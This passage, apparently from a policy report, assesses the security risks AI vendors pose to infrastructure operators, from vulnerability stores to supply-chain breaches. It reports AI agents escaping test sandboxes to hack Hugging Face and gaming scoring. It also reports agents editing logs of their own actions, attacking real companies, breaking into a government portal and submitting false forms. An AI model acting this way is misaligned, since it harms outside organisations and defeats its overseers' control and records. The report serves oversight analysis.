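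Confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported are the most sensitive, because nobody has started on a fix. The ledger lists only 193, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed "many additional bugs" that it lacks the capacity to report. The total could be in the thousands, since outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws and Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through that channel. Some of the difference is bugs that maintainers already knew about or do not intend to fix.

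Some evidence suggests that a thief would get less than these totals imply. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's later reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. But the 442 flaws were public, so defenders had a chance to fix them, and a thief would need only a few good entries from the unpublished list. Entries marked as duplicates also rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, some attackers could find them too without stealing anything, and keeping the list secret would help defenders only for a limited time.

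Faster fixing is therefore the most useful control. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will aim to share details of serious flaws after 30 days, and of others after 45, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The current limit is 90 days. It generally plans to hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Shorter deadlines reduce the time in which stolen details would be useful to an attacker. But a utility that schedules plant outages weeks ahead and waits for its control-system vendor to approve each fix could still be exposed when the details come out.

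The closest precedent is a suspected leak from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft tells security firms about flaws shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can prepare defences. In July 2025, attackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft linked some of the attackers to China and dated the first attempts to 7 July, the day before it released its first fixes. It reportedly investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details, and the next month it restricted what some Chinese firms received. The leak remains unconfirmed, and the attackers may have learned of the flaws some other way, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest that May. A leak from Anthropic's store of flaws could give attackers much more time than a leak from MAPP, because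 the store includes flaws that nobody has begun to fix.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies told the US government first, and they see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding the methods and the exact discovery dates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already given details in July of two other attacks, neither of which affected any system in use.

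A mathematical weakness takes much longer to repair than a coding error. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. When an algorithm is weak, every system that relies on it has to replace it, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the National Security Agency's warning that the signature checks built into some equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A utility with fifteen-year-old controllers could have such equipment, so a stolen method might work against it for years.

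The findings could also weaken the controls on updates. In iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the agency describes certificates and signatures as something that many systems, including software distribution, depend on at once. If one of the weaknesses let an attacker forge signatures, a plant could accept a false update as genuine. The companies have not named the algorithms, so operators cannot tell whether this applies to them. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be upgraded.

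The unreleased models are part of the store too, because anyone who stole one could probably use it to find the weaknesses again. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale written by RAND, a US research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report.

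Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but how many people at each company need to keep the working methods after the government has them is a separate question.

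### Many operators, one vendor

Suppose that 100 utilities each buy from a different vendor, and that each vendor has a 2% chance per year of a breach that reaches its customers. On average, attackers hit two utilities a year. If the breaches are independent of one another, the number of utilities hit follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k), for k from 10 to 100,

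which is about 3.4 in 100,000.

If all 100 operators use one vendor with the same 2% annual risk, the average is still two operators hit per year, but all 100 are hit together in 2% of years and none are hit in the other 98%.

A large vendor may be safer than a small one because it can afford a proper security team. If the shared vendor is five times safer, its yearly risk is 0.4% and the average number of victims falls from 2 to 0.4, so each utility is better off. But the chance of ten or more victims is also 0.4%, about 116 times higher than with separate vendors. The shared vendor would have to be roughly 580 times safer to bring that chance down to the same level. A utility manager could therefore reasonably choose the shared vendor, while a government, which has to cope with all the failures together, could reasonably worry about that choice.

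The 2% is an illustration, and the comparison is very sensitive to it:

| Yearly risk per separate vendor | Ten or more hit, separate vendors | Ten or more hit, one vendor five times safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 13 million | 0.2% |
| 2% | About 3.4 in 100,000 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 1% |

At 5% the result reverses, because separate breaches are then common enough to total ten fairly often. Sharing a vendor is still worse for the largest failures, since half the utilities would be breached in one year out of 100, which would almost never happen with separate vendors.

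The calculation also assumes that separate vendors fail independently, which is doubtful if they rely on the same cloud provider or software library. A 0.1% yearly chance that a common supplier brings them all down would raise the risk of ten or more victims with separate vendors from 3.4 to about 103 in 100,000. The safer shared vendor, if its 0.4% already includes the risk from that supplier, would then be only about four times as likely as separate vendors to cause a failure that large. Buying from different vendors therefore gives much less protection if they share a supplier.

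Another assumption is that a breach of the shared vendor reaches every customer. If it reached half of them, the chance of ten or more victims would not change. But the SolarWinds attackers hacked only a small fraction of the customers they could have reached. If each of the 100 utilities had a 5% chance of being hit when the vendor was breached, ten or more would be hit in about 2.8% of breaches, or roughly one year in 9,000 for the safer vendor. Spies are likely to be selective in this way, but an attacker who wants disruption has reason to hit as many customers as possible, and a faulty update affects customers indiscriminately.

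The shared vendor's assumed fivefold safety advantage could shrink as it gains customers, because attackers will spend more effort on a company that gives them access to 100 utilities than on one that gives them access to a single plant.

The vendor can limit how many utilities a single breach reaches by storing each customer's tokens separately and releasing each update to a few utilities first. If it starts with five and waits a week, a bad update harms at most five. That depends on someone noticing the problem within the week, and the spying through Orion went unnoticed for far longer.

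## How secure have AI companies proved to be?

Seven security incidents between August 2025 and October 2026 are the best public evidence of how well AI companies protect what customers entrust to them. One affected a company that sells an AI chat product, and the other six involved OpenAI or Anthropic. Five of those six began with software or a service from another company. There is no evidence that an attacker reached an operator's control systems in any of the seven incidents, though several exposed material that would help an attacker try.

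### Salesloft Drift: stolen connections

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk with their customers. Its owner, Salesloft, sells sales software and is not a frontier developer. These companies connect Drift to other systems, such as the Salesforce databases where many firms keep sales and support records, and Drift stores an access token for each connection.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing software code, from March to June 2025, according to The Record. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the GitHub break-in happened.

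Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the next stage for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Between 8 and 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft and about five months after the first known entry into the GitHub account.

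Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August Google reported that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of accounts through another Drift connection. Google advised customers to treat every token Drift held as compromised. An operator that relied on Salesloft's first notice would have had no reason to replace the tokens for its other Drift connections.

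The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and that by September only 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The real number is probably between the two, since the first figure counts organisations that the tokens could have exposed and the second depends on victims coming forward.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's AI contributed to the theft. The case still matters to operators because the attacker was collecting credentials for further break-ins. If a utility had once put a password in a support ticket, the attacker could have found it, and the utility might never connect a later intrusion to the chat agent.

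### Breaches at OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to see how people used the website where customers manage their access to its models. In November 2025 an attacker exported some of that data from Mixpanel's systems. According to Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, the attack began with a fraudulent text message, and Mixpanel had more than 11,000 corporate customers.

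According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the intruder on 9 November and told OpenAI it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. The data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the attacker got no chats, passwords, keys or payment details. In December it corrected its description of the victims, adding some ChatGPT users who had filed help requests or logged in to the same website.

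OpenAI stresses that nobody breached its own systems. That matters less to customers, who had given their details to OpenAI and may never have heard of Mixpanel. A list of the people who manage a utility's AI account would help an attacker write a convincing phishing email, and OpenAI warned customers to expect such messages. The company stopped using Mixpanel and tightened its security requirements for other suppliers.

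Two incidents in 2026 came closer to the channel OpenAI uses to deliver software. On 31 March attackers compromised Axios, a widely used code library. OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate that identifies an application as OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malicious code probably did not obtain the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI blamed its own configuration, which accepted new versions of the library automatically.

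On 13 May OpenAI disclosed a second case. Malicious code in TanStack, another shared library, had infected two employees' devices, and the attackers had taken some credentials from internal code repositories, which also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no altered software, no access to customer data and no sign that anyone misused the certificates. The company had been adding protections since the Axios incident, but the two devices had not yet received them.

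OpenAI delayed cancelling the exposed Mac certificate and gave users until 12 June to update, warning that older versions might stop working after that. It also arranged for Apple's systems to stop approving new software signed with the certificate. A month is probably enough to update an office laptop, but an operator that tests each change and schedules its installation could struggle to meet the deadline.

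### Break-ins by outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find and report security flaws. In 2026, two startups used these programmes to show how far they could get.

The first, Hacktron, entered OpenAI in July through its public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software. The forum shared a sign-in system with OpenAI's other services, and a flaw in that link let Hacktron's researchers take over staff accounts, some of which were connected to the company's internal code. The three researchers took under 72 hours and spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

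Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers submitted a harmless proposed code change as proof, then stopped and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. They had used a version of Claude with looser safeguards for approved security researchers. The test did not show whether a harmful change would have passed OpenAI's checks and reached customers.

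The second startup, Cathedral, reported in early October that it had broken into Anthropic. Its researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack the outside software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages among the data they reached.

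Anthropic confirms that Cathedral accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says that Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic took the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed the fixes, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

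Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications of its findings and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

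Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, which broke the story. He thought that Cathedral had found something significant, that outside applications are a serious problem for any company, and that Anthropic could have done much better.

The companies' accounts agree on enough to support that view. The failed attempt on Anthropic's own software suggests that it protects its core systems better than its business software. But some of what an operator shares with a vendor ends up in the business software. A sales record might show which products a utility uses, and engineers might discuss a customer's problem in an internal chat. Nobody has said whether the exposed records included infrastructure operators. Anthropic's monitoring evidently worked to some extent, but the agents had read sensitive material before it cut them off.

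OpenAI has since raised its rewards for outsiders who find such flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a top reward of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, about 26 times what Hacktron received. It also reports that OpenAI plans a security exercise with outside researchers.

### The OpenAI engineer

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

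CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the recorder had been in place for about two days. The recording may have begun much earlier. Prosecutors say the engineer had more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop and recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, at least one of them between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

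His motive remains in dispute. Prosecutors alleged that he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state, but said his computer held trade-secret material. The defence describes him as an over-curious tinkerer. A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gives the trial date as 20 January, which the defence hopes to postpone.

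OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. A log of opened files would not show what a hidden recorder had picked up, however, so the statement offers limited reassurance to customers that discuss sensitive matters with the company in person. The complaint also alleges that the engineer used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. An engineer would not normally need all of that information, so a tool that enforced least privilege might have refused some of the requests.

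### What an outside scan can measure

A Black Kite survey of 18,160 AI companies is better evidence of how common weak security is than individual cases are. It found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of the companies, or about 6,200, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Black Kite sells security ratings of suppliers, based largely on what it can observe from outside their networks. An outside scan typically identifies the software on a company's internet-facing computers and checks it against lists of known flaws. It can miss a fix or a separate safeguard that makes a flaw harmless, and it doesn't cover the inside of the network, where a company keeps its customer data, tokens and model weights. A firm that sells supplier ratings also gains customers when suppliers look risky.

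Even a perfect scan would reveal almost nothing about the leading developers. If ten of the 18,160 companies build frontier models, they make up less than 0.06% of the sample, and the headline figure would barely change whether all ten had critical flaws or none did. A scan of Anthropic's own computers also might not have found Cathedral's route, which ran through other companies' products. The survey is more relevant to the smaller firms that build AI into products for utilities. Even if the one-in-three rate is somewhat inflated, it is a good reason to ask how quickly those firms install fixes.

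### How operators judge their vendors

Some operators rely on a vendor's reputation instead. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) is a study of shadow AI, meaning staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. It is based on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 32 people at 27 Australian organisations in energy, communications, and water and sewerage, held between December 2025 and April 2026. The researchers recruited the participants, mostly senior managers and technology leaders, through professional networks and coded the transcripts to find common themes.

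Some participants expressed strong confidence in the major AI companies. One called them "big trusted vendors", and another thought that such large companies would not risk their reputations by mishandling data. Others were less sure and asked what internal controls the vendors had, or complained that vendors changed products and models without notice.

The study cannot show how common either view is, because its sample is small and comes from one country, and managers were describing their own organisations. The question still matters in practice, because all but one of the organisations reported shadow AI. Staff had put engineering drawings and regulatory submissions into public AI tools, and one organisation's monitoring raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

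Reputation is some guide to how an AI company will behave, because a well-known company has a lot to lose by misusing a customer's data, and a large one can respond quickly, as OpenAI did when it fixed Hacktron's findings in 14 hours. Reputation is a weaker guide to whether outsiders can get in, since that can also depend on the company's suppliers. Mixpanel held OpenAI customers' details, and the weak point at Anthropic was business software whose makers nobody has named.

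### Has an attacker crossed into an operator's control systems?

No attacker is publicly known to have gone from a frontier developer into an operator's control systems. The closest case to a crossing between companies involved no outside attacker. Two OpenAI agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026). The table shows how much further each of the seven incidents would have had to go to reach an operator's control systems.

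| Incident | What the intruder obtained or could have obtained | What an attacker would still have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Customers' sales and support records, possibly with passwords and keys | A credential that opened an operator's own network, and a path from there to the plant |
| Mixpanel | Names and email addresses of OpenAI's customers | An employee who fell for a false message, and a path to the plant |
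| Axios and TanStack (two incidents) | Possibly the means to sign software as OpenAI | An operator that installed a forged application on a computer with access to the plant |
| Hacktron | OpenAI staff accounts and internal code | A harmful change that passed OpenAI's checks and reached an operator |
| Cathedral | Customer contacts and internal messages | A token or remote account that still worked on an operator's systems |
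| OpenAI engineer | Recordings of meetings, according to prosecutors | Some form of access to an operator, which a conversation would rarely provide |

Of these incidents, Drift is the most likely to have led to further intrusions that nobody has traced, because a real attacker had months to use the stolen credentials elsewhere. Hacktron and Cathedral stopped and reported what they had found, but an attacker with the same access would have had no reason to stop and might have tried to stay unnoticed for as long as the SolarWinds intruders did.

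There have also been few routes through AI developers into critical infrastructure. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of no unapproved agents at any of the 27 organisations, and the AI use they did hear about was mostly staff typing questions into a chatbot. The developers' own programmes for infrastructure are less than a year old.

Such a short record is weak evidence about the risk. Between the launch of Project Glasswing in April and early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together accumulated about 16 company-months of this work. If each had a 2% yearly chance of a breach that reached operators, the chance of no such breach in that time would be 0.98^(16/12), or about 97%. With a 20% yearly chance, it would still be about 74%.

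## Can the vendor's own models become the intruder?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. No outside attacker was involved; the models were carrying out tasks the companies had set, mostly in tests with some safeguards turned off. In the publicly known cases, no model reached the control systems of a utility or hospital, but these incidents are relevant to what an agent might do with access to such systems.

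### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well it can find and exploit software flaws, to help decide what safeguards it needs. For these tests, OpenAI turns off the filters that normally block hacking and runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the open internet. In July 2026, two models left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now generally available. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the hacking.

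In August OpenAI published a technical report with the sequence of events:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July.
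- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
- **19 to 21 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its responsibility on 21 July.

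Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already seen agents using the internet without permission a month before the June alert. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew the activity came from a test, which probably made it look less serious.

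The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where Axios reports they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data. Still, if a vendor's test agents could reach its customers' access tokens, its experiments would put those customers at risk.

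OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving it as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could get those answers accepted. They also altered records of their own actions. An operator investigating an agent's mistake therefore needs logs that the agent cannot edit, just as it needs logs that a vendor's engineers cannot edit.

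### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. All three incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. Claude was told to break into a fictional company and that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

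The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
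- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It had happened in January, also during one of Irregular's exercises. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did in each run, and found nothing else as serious.

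In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had wrongly been told that everything they could reach was simulated. On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that view. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

The company based this partly on an experiment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the same kind of experiment, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

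Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Chance could move the Mythos 5 figure by about six percentage points either way, so the improvement is real, but the newer models still took harmful actions in nearly a third of runs.

It is hard to judge how much that third matters. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network. But Mythos 5 gave the same reason during the real incident, when it was wrong.

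Not every case involved an open connection that nobody knew about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

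### Agents on government websites

Models in cybersecurity tests are told to attack something, so it is not very surprising that some attacked the wrong target. The cases involving government websites are harder to explain that way, because most of those tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected, though this was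 unconfirmed at the time.

Anthropic published a set of milder cases on 9 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of them as what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish its calculation. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that government bodies normally charge for. On one of those occasions, a company researcher was using the model for internal work, not testing it.

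Claude also submitted real forms. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step, but it expected another confirmation page and submitted the form several times. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form switched to the real website when the copy failed to load. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*, the US State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August and processed none of them.

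The best-known case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one belonging to the Philadelphia police. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description, although the page described no suspect. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic thinks the model was generating sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

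Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, and the harm was small. But they weaken its September judgment that the behaviour in its test incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Australian agent had no such instruction, but it broke into a government server when it could not find the figures it was looking for.

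### How long it took to find out

The table shows when the models acted, when their developers realised, and when the affected organisations heard about it.

| Case | Models acted | Developer found out | Developer told the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| First three Anthropic test incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July |
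| Fourth Anthropic test incident | January | August | By 9 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | 11 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

In both government cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew anything had happened. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Australian break-in and another 30 to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine to report it. Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable".

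Both companies were slow to discover the incidents because they were largely searching old records. OpenAI found the Australian case while reviewing billions of past runs. Anthropic says that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a system that blocks suspicious actions during a run and alerts a person. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's automatic tools blocked every case from the October report when the company tested them. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools would catch new kinds of mistake, since Anthropic already knew what these ones looked like. Anthropic has restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

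The affected organisations mostly failed to notice too. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs, and neither had Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the investigation would also examine why government systems missed the breach.

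The handling of OpenAI's report, once it came, is a useful warning for operators. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI wrote to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

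Albanese criticised OpenAI for using a public mailbox, and it is hard to see why a company with a trusted access programme for governments did not telephone someone. But the mailbox existed for this purpose, and a small water utility might not check such an inbox every day. An operator can avoid some of this delay by giving each of its AI vendors the name and number of a person to call. It cannot do this with developers it has no relationship with, and the Australian portal shows that their agents may also reach its systems.

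Public disclosure has also depended partly on outsiders. After Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki websites as message boards and said that such incidents needed more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

### The Pentagon allegation

The case that most resembles an agent working inside an operator is also the least certain. On 29 October, WIRED magazine reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor from the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent, to a US Defense Department system. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) summarises the allegation. The contractor gave the agent their own login to automate coding and cloud server setup,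 which gave it administrative access for about two months. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which is on the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent appears to have sent the contractor's credentials and a map of that network to an outside website.

Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) points out that the company did not identify the investigators or say whether it denies that the agent was connected at all. The Defense Department declined to comment. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system, and it is unclear whether Accenture had a legal duty to report anything.

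The public evidence does not settle who is right. If WIRED's sources are accurate, the contractor's login already gave access to the system, so nobody had to break in. The agent was also a commercial product, not a test model with its safeguards removed. Something similar could happen at a plant if a maintenance contractor under time pressure connected a personal agent to its network.

### What carries over to operators

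The strongest reassurance for operators is that the most serious cases involved models without their normal safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked all three of the main test incidents, and that a separate check on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Both companies were assessing their own products, but their findings are plausible because the filters are designed to detect hacking and the models were plainly hacking.

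The argument is weaker for operators and security firms that join trusted access programmes, because those programmes relax the same filters. Partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without its cyber safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing safety practices for them. A firm testing a power grid's defences with such a model would be working on a real grid, but would otherwise be in much the same position as Irregular.

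Filters that look for hacking are also unlikely to stop an agent that is using its own permissions. At Hugging Face, the agents had to get out of a sandbox and into another company's network. An agent that a utility has connected to its maintenance system starts with a valid login, so its mistakes would look like authorised work in the utility's monitoring. Haiku 4.5 submitted a police tip without hacking anything, and an agent with permission to change pump settings could choose a bad setting the same way.

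Anthropic's search gives a rough idea of how rare serious misbehaviour is. In six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, the model broke into a real system. The rate in a utility's ordinary work is probably far lower, because the model had been told to attack something in those runs. If it is 100 times lower, which is only a guess, a utility that gave its agent 100 tasks a day would expect one such run about every 64 years. Together, 1,000 such utilities would expect about 15 a year, so a risk that is small for one plant can be serious for a regulator, as with a shared vendor.

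Some practices that Anthropic now asks of its testing partners would also suit a utility. One is to tell the agent what it may and may not touch, phrased as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic also wants monitoring that can end a run when the agent exceeds its limits.

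Another practice is to check beforehand that the task is possible, because impossible or very difficult tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22% of the test. The Australian agent could not get its data, and the visa applications began with a form that would not load. Plants have similar obstacles, such as a failed sensor, an offline vendor portal, or an interlock (a safety device that prevents a pump from starting in dangerous conditions). An agent ordered to restore water pressure might treat the interlock as another restriction to work around.

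Instructions alone are not enough to prevent this, since Haiku 4.5 submitted a form after being told to stop before submitting it. The utility's own equipment has to enforce the limit, for example through read-only access. An agent with read-only access could still send plant data to the wrong place, as WIRED's sources allege happened with data at the Pentagon, but it could not override the interlock or start the pump.

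## Could an AI developer alter, restrict or switch off a system its customer relies on?

A developer that serves its model over the internet can change, restrict or withdraw it at any time. If the model runs on the customer's own network, the developer may have no way to reach it, but the developer's training still largely determines how it behaves. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, brought that difference before two federal courts, which reached different results.

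### The two limits Anthropic kept

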